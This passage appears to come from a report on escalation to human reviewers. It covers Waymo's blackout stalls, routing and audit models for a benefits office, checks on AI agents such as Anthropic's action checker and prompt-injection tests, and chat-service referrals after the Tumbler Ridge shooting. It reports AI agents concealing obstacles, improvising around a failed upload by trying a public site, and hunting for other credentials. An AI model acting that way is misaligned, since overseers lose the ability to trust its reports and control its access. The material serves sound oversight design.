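Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, gave a different account of the start at a hearing in March. She said problems with the cars began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But between noon and 11 pm, the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area, and some stopped more than once. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had causes such as ordinary congestion, so the total of 1,593 doesn't show how many cars were waiting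 for an agent.

At least three of the stopped cars hindered the emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)).

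Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Each request was reasonable on its own, but one power cut led many cars to send nearly the same request, and Waymo had not adapted the procedure to its larger fleet.

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo over school buses, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" more than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars ran into trouble, and worried that the same thing could happen after an earthquake. Waymo told the March hearing that it had not paused immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations, which is a good reason to finish trips already under way but not to start new ones. It had also relied on the power company's estimates of when electricity would return,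 which proved too optimistic.

The cars' behaviour while waiting also contributed to the problem. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not qualify as Level 4. Some robotaxis also blocked others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could waste time, because an agent might clear a car to move while the one in front was still waiting.

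### What a staffing ratio can show

Waymo later reported having about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. The figure dates from February 2026, and Waymo has not published the number on duty during the blackout.

The ratio doesn't explain the backlog. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could give 8,400 answers an hour, more than the number of dark signals the cars crossed all day. So answers may have taken much longer, or far fewer agents may have been available to San Francisco. Smith suggests another possibility, that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Some experts suspected at the time that mobile networks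 had failed, though Waymo blamed the number of requests in its filing.

An outsider could not judge whether 70 agents are enough without knowing how often cars send requests in normal conditions and in a surge, how long each request takes to answer, and how long a car can safely wait. Waymo treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret. A benefits office buying software should insist on the equivalent figures from its supplier, or measure them in its silent trial.

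### Waymo's fix and the rules that followed

Waymo added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, which should help them react sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there more context and removes much of the repeated confirmation work. The company said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but a representative could not tell city supervisors how many people it had added (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026)).

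A fix for blackouts may not help with other disruptions. Stalled Waymo cars caused a large traffic jam during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*. The mayor then asked the state to require proof that autonomous vehicles are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic patterns.

Regulators have mostly dealt with the connection between companies and emergency services. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require a company to:

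- answer first responders within 30 seconds;
- tell its cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request;
- update its plan for working with first responders every year;
- report when its vehicles become immobilised.

The rules also set standards for remote staff and let the state limit the size of a company's fleet. The 30-second limit applies to calls from firefighters and police, so a company could meet it while its own cars waited much longer for an agent. The 30-second limit would still have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold.

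Texas is also introducing licences and mandatory emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would require a 24-hour hotline and apply a two-minute limit like California's nationwide, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026).

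Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argue that a company should have to meet extra permit requirements once its fleet passes a certain size, to show that it can handle large-scale failures (Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). Approving a fleet only once could miss such failures, because a confirmation procedure that works for 100 cars may fail for 1,000. Koopman also suggests mock disaster drills with city officials. A benefits office could run a cheaper drill by putting 50 altered forms an hour through a test copy of its software and seeing how staff cope.

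### Four remedies for a surge

The table applies four remedies to the changed benefits form, which produces 50 escalations an hour for six caseworkers.

| Remedy | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Call in five reserve caseworkers | Capacity rises to 55 an hour, so the backlog slowly shrinks | Reserves need training and regular practice |
| Review urgent claims first | An urgent claim waits about two minutes for the next free caseworker | Other claims wait longer |
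| Give one answer for every claim with the same problem | Escalations return to about 25 an hour | A wrong answer affects all of those claims |
| Suspend decisions on the new form | The software stops making errors on it | Applicants still need decisions |

When one cause produces most of the surge, the best remedy is to answer the question once and reuse the answer. An experienced caseworker works out what the new field means, a second checks it independently, and the software applies the answer to every affected claim. Staff should then review a sample of those claims, because one mistake applied to all of them could do more damage than 25 separate reviews an hour would have done. This remedy won't work if each claim is unusual for a different reason.

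The office can start prioritizing claims immediately at almost no cost, but this doesn't reduce the total work. To tell which claims are urgent, it needs a record of when each applicant's rent is due. SFCTA reports that Waymo has also introduced a form of triage. Waymo should prioritize cars by who is blocked behind them as well as by how long the cars have waited.

Reserve staff can handle surges of claims that can't all be resolved with the same answer. Keeping five trained caseworkers idle would be expensive, so the office could train people in other departments and have them review claims one day a month. The reserves must be able to start quickly, because even an hour after the form changes, 20 claims will already be waiting, and clearing them will take four hours.

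Suspending a robotaxi service works well because parked cars stop sending requests and most passengers can travel some other way. Suspending it early works better, since a car already stuck in a junction may need a tow truck. A company can also limit the suspension to the trips that are causing trouble. According to GrowSF, Waymo temporarily kept its cars off freeways in May 2026 after seven of them drove into construction lanes on Bay Area freeways.

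The benefits office can't stop people from applying, so if it turned the software off completely, caseworkers would face 125 claims an hour instead of 50. It would do better to hold only claims on the new form, make advance payments to people who urgently need money, and let the software keep processing claims on the old form.

The office should set triggers for the other remedies in advance, as it did for suspending automatic decisions. For example, it could alert a manager after 15 escalations for the same reason within an hour, and call in reserves when the expected wait for an urgent claim exceeds a set limit. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires the system to treat an action as denied if no operator can reach the case before the action becomes irreversible. For the benefits office, that means holding back the decision letter, not refusing the claim.

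### Routing cases to busy reviewers

The benefits office's escalation rule gave each review a fixed cost of 20. When there is a backlog, a review also delays every claim behind it. Recent routing research tries to account for this delay.

Saketos and colleagues, whose system escalates less as the queue grows, show how quickly the cost of delay adds up. In one version of their model, an expert finishes at most one case per round, with probability μ, and the expected cost of clearing b waiting cases is

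D(b) = waiting cost per round × b(b + 1) / (2μ)

A backlog of 60 therefore costs nearly four times as much to clear as a backlog of 30. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts always finished a case before the next one arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs down when they were slower. The model assumes that experts are always right, which makes escalation look better than it would in a real office.

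Saketos and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Lykouris and Weng (2025), whose system learns to classify cases while controlling which ones enter human review and in what order. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns which of several people or models is best at each kind of case while keeping each one's workload within a long-run limit. Such a limit wouldn't necessarily protect the benefits office from the changed form, since the office's average for the week was already within capacity.

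Escalating less when reviewers are busy is risky, because the surge in cases may be due to the software becoming less reliable. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model both the backlog and changes in reliability. Their best policy raises the risk threshold for escalation as the backlog grows, but lowers it when the model's reliability deteriorates, even though this lengthens the queue. They also prove that beyond a certain point, no policy can maintain the safety standard without an ever-growing queue. Suppose the benefits office would have to escalate 30% of claims, or 37.5 an hour, to keep its promised reliability, but its six caseworkers can review only 30 an hour. Changing the threshold can't solve this, so the office has to find more staff, improve the software or take on fewer claims.

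Reviewers also adjust in ways that no routing rule records. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how long a person should spend checking an AI system's draft. More checking catches more errors but delays other work. A simplified version of the cost is

cost = θr + Lπe^(−κr)

Here r is the time spent on the review, θ is the cost of each minute, L is the cost of an error that gets through, π is the initial chance of an error, and κ is how quickly checking reduces that chance. The review time that minimizes the combined expected cost of reviewing and missed errors leaves an error chance of θ/(κL). If congestion doubles the cost of a caseworker's minute, that remaining chance doubles too.

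Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of error, an error costs 400, and each minute of checking removes about 18% of the remaining risk. At the office's normal cost for a caseworker's time, the best review takes 13 minutes and leaves a 2.1% chance of error. When that cost doubles, the best review takes 10 minutes and leaves a 4.2% chance. Reviewers' accuracy on a quiet day therefore doesn't reliably predict their accuracy during a surge.

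*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on total review time, such as 100 hours a week, with automatic rules deciding which cases enter the queue. The cap doesn't create more time, but managers then have to choose openly which cases go without review, instead of leaving tired staff to shorten every review a little.

### What a falling escalation rate means

After launch, a drop in escalations from 200 to 120 a day saves 16 hours of caseworkers' time, which managers may welcome. But the number of escalations alone doesn't show whether the software has improved or has started giving high confidence scores to claims it gets wrong.

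| Change | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations fall | The software handles more claims correctly | The detector no longer notices unusual claims | Audit claims the software decided alone |
| Escalations rise | A new scheme has opened | A scanner or data feed is faulty | Sort escalations by cause |
| Caseworkers agree with the software more often | Its proposals are better | Caseworkers no longer open the documents | Add test cases with known answers |
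| Appeals fall | There are fewer wrong refusals | Letters no longer explain how to appeal | Audit refusals |

Checking only escalated claims won't reveal a blind detector, because the errors it misses are among the claims the software kept. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the same reasoning before launch. It judges a rule by the answers that the rule would release without review, and looks for one that satisfies

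P(wrong released answers ≤ α × all released answers) ≥ 1 − δ

where α is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is the accepted risk of approving a rule that exceeds it. With 800 automatic decisions a day and an α of 3%, the limit is 24 wrong decisions. The method assigns thresholds at random during a pilot, so experts can evaluate several possible rules without checking every case under each one.

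The benefits office's software decides 800 claims a day without human review. If staff audit 16 of these each day, chosen at random, which takes about three hours, they will check 320 claims in 20 working days. They will find about 10 errors if the error rate is the expected 3%, and about 19 if it has doubled to 6%.

Chance can make this difference hard to see. If the office investigates whenever it finds 16 or more errors in 20 days, it will raise a false alarm in about one of every 30 such periods and catch a doubled error rate about four times in five. Over 20 days at the doubled rate, the software will make about 960 wrong decisions instead of 480, so this audit is too slow to be the only protection.

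The office can get faster warnings, without establishing any right answers, by watching for sudden changes in the confidence scores, the share of refusals or the number of claims from one employer. Such a change doesn't prove that accuracy has changed, but staff can respond by auditing more claims of the kind affected, provided they don't count the extra claims as a random sample when estimating the overall error rate.

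### Testing the reviewers

The office can add test cases to the caseworkers' queue to check whether they still decide escalated claims well, which an audit of automatic decisions can't show. Test cases are copies of old claims, with changed names, for which an expert panel has already established the right answer. Caseworkers should know that test cases exist but not be able to recognise them, and the system must block any letter or payment resulting from one.

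Five test cases a day take one hour of work and give 100 results in 20 days. If caseworkers get 90 right, the margin of error is about six percentage points. That is enough to detect a large drop in the group's accuracy, but with six caseworkers, each person will have reviewed only about 17 cases, so the office shouldn't discipline anyone over two mistakes.

The test cases have to be as difficult as real escalated claims, because a check that catches someone clicking at random may miss someone who is getting tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined records of people labelling small photographs. Nine of them passed the dataset's attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

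Professionals' performance can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, meaning the radiologists raised more false alarms. Differences between the groups or cases at each time could explain some of the drop, so a hospital should measure its own radiologists before changing their shifts.

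Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers get 93% of escalated claims right in the morning and 83% in the afternoon. Their average of 88% is just above the 87% that the office needs for its promised 95% joint reliability. But in the afternoon, joint reliability is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.83 = 94.2%, below the promised 95%. The office should therefore spread test cases across the day and include some during surges. It could then add more breaks or schedule the hardest claims for the morning.

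Mou and colleagues built a system that automatically decides whether to send a reviewer the next case, based on the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hateful messages, it was more accurate than methods that didn't account for changes over time. The reviewers were simulated, although one set followed the accuracy patterns of real people. A benefits office may learn whether a decision was right only weeks later, after an appeal, so it would have much less information about a caseworker's current accuracy.

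### When to test again

The software, the applicants and the review process can all change after the joint test. *READY or Not*, which set out the test procedure the office used, also gives rules for which parts of the test to repeat after a change.

| What changes | Example at the benefits office | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption about the deployment | Caseworkers' accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, or reviews cost more | Recalculate from the existing records |
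| The definition of a correct decision | A right answer no longer counts if the software ignored a bank statement | Rescore the saved runs, if they contain the necessary information |
| The software, its tools or the population | The supplier replaces the model, or self-employed applicants are added | Run the system again and repeat the whole test |

These rules save work only if the office keeps good records. To rescore an old run under the bank statement rule, the office needs to know which documents the software opened. If it saved only "grant" or "refuse", it has to run the claim again. Each result should also identify the exact versions of the model, software, scoring method and test claims, and corrections should create a new record instead of overwriting the old one.

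If caseworkers' accuracy falls and the office lowers the threshold to compensate, it can use old records to choose the new threshold but still needs fresh claims to test it. The daily audit and test cases can supply some of these claims.

A supplier could replace the underlying language model without telling the office. The contract should require notice, but the office can also check for changes by running the same 100 old claims through the software every night. Some models' answers vary slightly from one run to the next, so the office first needs to measure the normal variation. If 20 answers change on a night when two usually do, staff should suspend automatic decisions until the supplier explains what it changed and the office has repeated the test.

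## Escalation in AI agents and chat services

The benefits software makes one decision about each claim, so a caseworker can check it before the letter goes out. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools to search records, send messages or move money. A chat service holds conversations that may continue for weeks. In both, a case that starts out ordinary can pass a single check and then become dangerous.

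Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle 500 refund requests a day. For each one, the agent reads the customer's message, finds the order, checks the warehouse's record of returned goods, works out the amount, sends the money and emails the customer. If each request takes ten actions, the agent performs 5,000 actions a day. If each action had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, nearly one request in ten would contain a mistake.

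### What changes when there are many steps

A shop that uses an AI agent has to check for unusual cases at every step, not only when a customer's message arrives. For example, a request for a €40 refund on a kettle looks routine until the agent finds that the warehouse has no record of the return.

A person's answer also changes the rest of the run, so the shop can't test a new escalation rule by replaying saved runs. For example, if an employee tells the agent to ask the customer for a postal receipt, the customer's reply may raise a new problem.

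An agent can also cause trouble by stopping halfway. If it emails "your refund is on its way" and then pauses before paying, the shop has made a promise it may not keep. The agent should leave the steps that are hardest to undo until last. In its minimal risk condition, the agent pays nothing, keeps the request open and tells the customer that a person is looking at it.

The agent also partly determines whether a person gets involved. At the benefits office, a claim goes to a caseworker when its score crosses the threshold, but an agent that can't find the return record may ask an employee, search elsewhere or continue without it.

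### Three triggers for the refund agent

| Trigger | A refund it catches | A refund it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: a person approves refunds above €200 or to a new bank account | €900 for a laptop | €40 for the wrong kettle |
| Separate model: compares each action with the customer's request | The whole order, when the customer asked about one item | The right item and amount, but nothing came back |
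| The agent stops and asks | One of two kettles, when the customer didn't say which | Any problem the agent overlooks or works around |

Fixed rules suit actions that are irreversible, costly or outside the task, such as changing a customer's password during a refund, because the agent's reasoning can't override them. A refund limit has to apply to the customer's total, or four refunds of €150 could go through when a single refund of €600 would be blocked. A rule against every irreversible action would be too broad, because every request ends with an email, which can't be unsent, so the rule would stop them all.

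Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Fixed rules first allow harmless actions, such as reading a file. The checker then quickly allows or blocks each remaining action, blocking when in doubt, and reasons at more length about those it blocked. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

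When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the case goes to a person. If the agent is running where no person can answer, the process ends.

On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. If those rates held for the refund agent, the first stage alone would stop about 425 harmless actions a day and the full checker about 20. The checker was worse at catching actions that went beyond what a user wanted, missing 17% of 52 real examples. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

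In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. A shop would face the same difficulty with a customer who writes "please sort this order out", which does not clearly ask the agent to cancel the items that haven't shipped.

Having the agent ask the customer can take the least work of the three, because the agent may already have found that two orders match, and the customer can answer "Which kettle do you mean?" in a few seconds. But a shop shouldn't rely on the agent's questions alone, because a customer can hide instructions in a message or an attached file, and the agent may follow them without asking anything.

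Defences against such hidden instructions have improved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by the firm Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the checker on. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with its own automatic reviewer on, 5.83% succeeded. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wants more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from tools and data that could do harm. The shop can take the second approach by giving the agent a payment tool that pays only to the original card.

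### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let all its actions go ahead automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

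Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The figures also do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

Anthropic's own employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

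For agents that other companies build on Claude through its API, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. About half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can run the code and undo most changes, so a business whose agents send money should expect a much higher share of irreversible actions.

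Programmers also tend to be at the screen while the agent works. Nobody at the shop watches 500 refunds, so the shop can't count on an employee to interrupt a bad one and has to build in points where the agent stops.

### Approval fatigue

Having a person approve every action would take the shop's staff about 14 hours a day, at ten seconds for each of 5,000 approvals. It might also be a weak safeguard, because people who get too many requests stop examining them, which is called approval fatigue.

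Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

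| Result | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Stopped by the tester | 143 (13.6%) |
| Stopped by the automatic checker | 937 (89%) |
| Stopped by the checker but approved by the tester | 800 |
| Stopped by the tester but allowed by the checker | 6 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people.

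Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the checker the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so developers may take more care in real projects. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is far too low for human approval to be the main protection. Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions but notes that the checker still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

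Constant requests for approval also lead people to turn off permission checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will reflect taste, but the gap suggests that the shop should ask its staff fewer questions and include more information in each. An employee could see the order, the return record and the proposed payment on one screen, and make a single decision. The screen should not recommend an answer, because people are prone to automation bias.

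### Whether agents ask when instructions are incomplete

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic sorted the reasons from a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
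| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The 13% is a share of the stops, so it doesn't measure how often Claude Code received an incomplete request and guessed. Anthropic also acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Language models may answer even when a request lacks necessary information, as they did in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, so the shop also needs to count the times a question was needed but not asked.

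OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as better than earlier models at deciding when to ask. It fills in routine details from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but still waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. The refund agent would therefore draft the email while waiting to hear which kettle the customer returned, but wouldn't pay the refund until it knew.

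The shop can test whether the agent asks for missing information by giving it 100 complete requests and a copy of each with a necessary fact removed, such as which item the customer is returning. If the agent asks a question about 70 of the incomplete requests and five of the complete ones, it has guessed 30 times when it should have asked, and has asked five needless questions. The shop needs both counts, because an agent that asked about every request would never guess but would ask many needless questions.

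### Obstacles that the agent does not mention

An agent can also fail to report an obstacle it couldn't get past. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported this problem in November 2026. The two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

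OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a related complaint from some early testers, who found that the models ended tasks prematurely. OpenAI thought some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements, and a few early reviews can't show how common the problem is.

Suppose the warehouse's return file is missing for 20 of the day's refund requests. If the agent reports all 20, employees can phone the warehouse. If it reports only eight, the other 12 customers get their money and the shop's records show those refunds as completed. Even skilled employees can't correct these 12 cases, because they never see them.

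The other two triggers may not help. Each refund is for €40, well below the limit, and a separate model given only the customer's message and the payment will find that they match. Anthropic's checker works this way, since it isn't given the output of the agent's tools. This protects it from instructions hidden in files but prevents it from checking whether the agent found a detail in a record or made it up.

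Agents also tend to improvise when they hit an obstacle. Anthropic describes a case in its own offices where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, an agent that couldn't log in began searching for other credentials.

OpenAI's added instructions are part of Codex, so a shop that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 Astra would have to write and test similar ones. It can test them by removing the return record from 50 test requests and counting how many of the agent's reports mention that the record is missing.

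Escalation is safer still when it doesn't depend on what the agent reports. The payment tool can block a refund unless the warehouse system supplies a return number or an employee authorises the payment. The shop's software can also log every failed search and hold any refund that follows one. A fixed rule then sends the case with the missing file to a person, whether or not the agent mentions that the file is missing.

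### Messages about suicide and violence

In a chat service, the danger may be something the user does after the conversation. The company has to decide who to tell about the risk, and telling anyone exposes the user's private messages to someone they didn't write to.

OpenAI treats danger to the user and danger to others differently. As Gizmodo reported in 2025, ChatGPT's training is to steer people who write about harming themselves towards support, while conversations about plans to harm others go to human reviewers. Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

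1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated systems detect a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to get in touch first.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and encourages them to check in. It contains no details of the chat.

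The user agrees to this in advance and the contact learns very little, so a false alarm does much less harm than an unexpected visit from the police would. But it only covers people who set it up before a crisis. ChatGPT only encourages everyone else to call a helpline, the emergency services or someone they trust, although parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a similar alert.

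The user's consent alone does not determine how threats to other people are handled. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process as of April. Automated systems flag an account, and trained reviewers read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If the investigation shows an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

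A message may look harmless on its own even when the whole conversation does not, so the systems have to look for patterns over time. The chatbot's own safeguards can also weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2025. A service that tests its detector only on single messages will therefore miss some of the most important cases.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Two of the victims were members of the shooter's family, and six were pupils and staff at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gives the company's account of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect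 Months Ago* (2026) adds details from people familiar with the company's discussions.

1. In June 2025, the user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and an automated system flagged the account.
2. The case went to human review, to settle whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police.
3. About a dozen employees debated it. Some saw a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police.
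4. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which its rules required for a referral.
5. After the shooting, when the police had released the name, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account. It passed this on to the police.

OpenAI publicly confirmed the central facts. The Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had considered a referral, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that it banned the account without making one. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) covers a magazine's later allegations about what the chatbot told the shooter. The magazine did not describe its sources.

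The detector flagged the account, and the case reached people with the authority to act. The company did not tell the police because the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. More sensitive detection would not have changed that decision, though it might have found the second account.

The ban stopped the user from continuing on that account, but it also meant OpenAI could no longer see what the user wrote there. A company that bans someone it considers potentially violent needs a good way to recognise that person's next account, or it will know less about them after the ban.

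In the letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of its automated thresholds.

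O'Leary dated the work with experts on those criteria to "several months" before the letter, written 16 days after the shooting, so at least some of the revision seems to have begun before the attack. If OpenAI had applied the looser criteria to accounts it had recently banned, it might have referred this account in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review in the letter. An organisation that loosens an escalation rule should apply the new rule to recent cases that didn't meet the old one.

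OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Victims' families are suing the company, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police already knew the shooter. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report about violent scenarios might have meant more to officers who knew that history than to OpenAI's staff, who presumably didn't, but it might also have led to another visit that changed nothing.

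### Missed warnings and false reports

The Tumbler Ridge decision looks clearer now than it could have in June 2025, when the reviewers had to distinguish this user from novelists, frightened people and teenagers trying to shock. If a chat service's detector flagged 100,000 harmless accounts a year and 100 whose owners would go on to attack someone, about one in 1,000 flagged accounts would belong to a future attacker.

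| Reviewers' rule | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: report 70% of the dangerous and 1% of the harmless | 70 | 1,000 |
| Loose: report 90% of the dangerous and 5% of the harmless | 90 | 5,000 |

The looser rule reports 20 more dangerous people, but it also adds 200 false reports for each of them. Whether that is worth it depends on how the police respond. A phone call from an officer trained in mental health is a modest burden for a chance to prevent a massacre, but sending armed officers to the door of someone who is unwell could cause a death.

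OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police contact causes. A less visible harm is that people who expect a chat service to report them may stop writing about violent thoughts, including people the chatbot might have steered towards help.

Users have some reason to be wary of how much OpenAI knows about them. In May 2026, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators found that the company had broken privacy laws in handling personal information. Their findings concerned matters such as training data, not referrals to the police, and OpenAI has since limited the personal information it trains on. But a company that reads more conversations to find dangerous users also has more sensitive information to protect.

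David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. This would take the decision away from executives whose company could be hurt by a false report or a scandal, and it would apply to every service. It would not remove the trade-off, and if the threshold were badly chosen, every company would make the same mistake.

Choosing one well requires figures on referrals and their results. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but those are requests OpenAI received, not warnings it sent. A regulator would need to know how many accounts reviewers considered, how many they reported and how many of those reports the police found credible. It would also need an independent panel to re-examine a random sample of the cases reviewers decided not to report.
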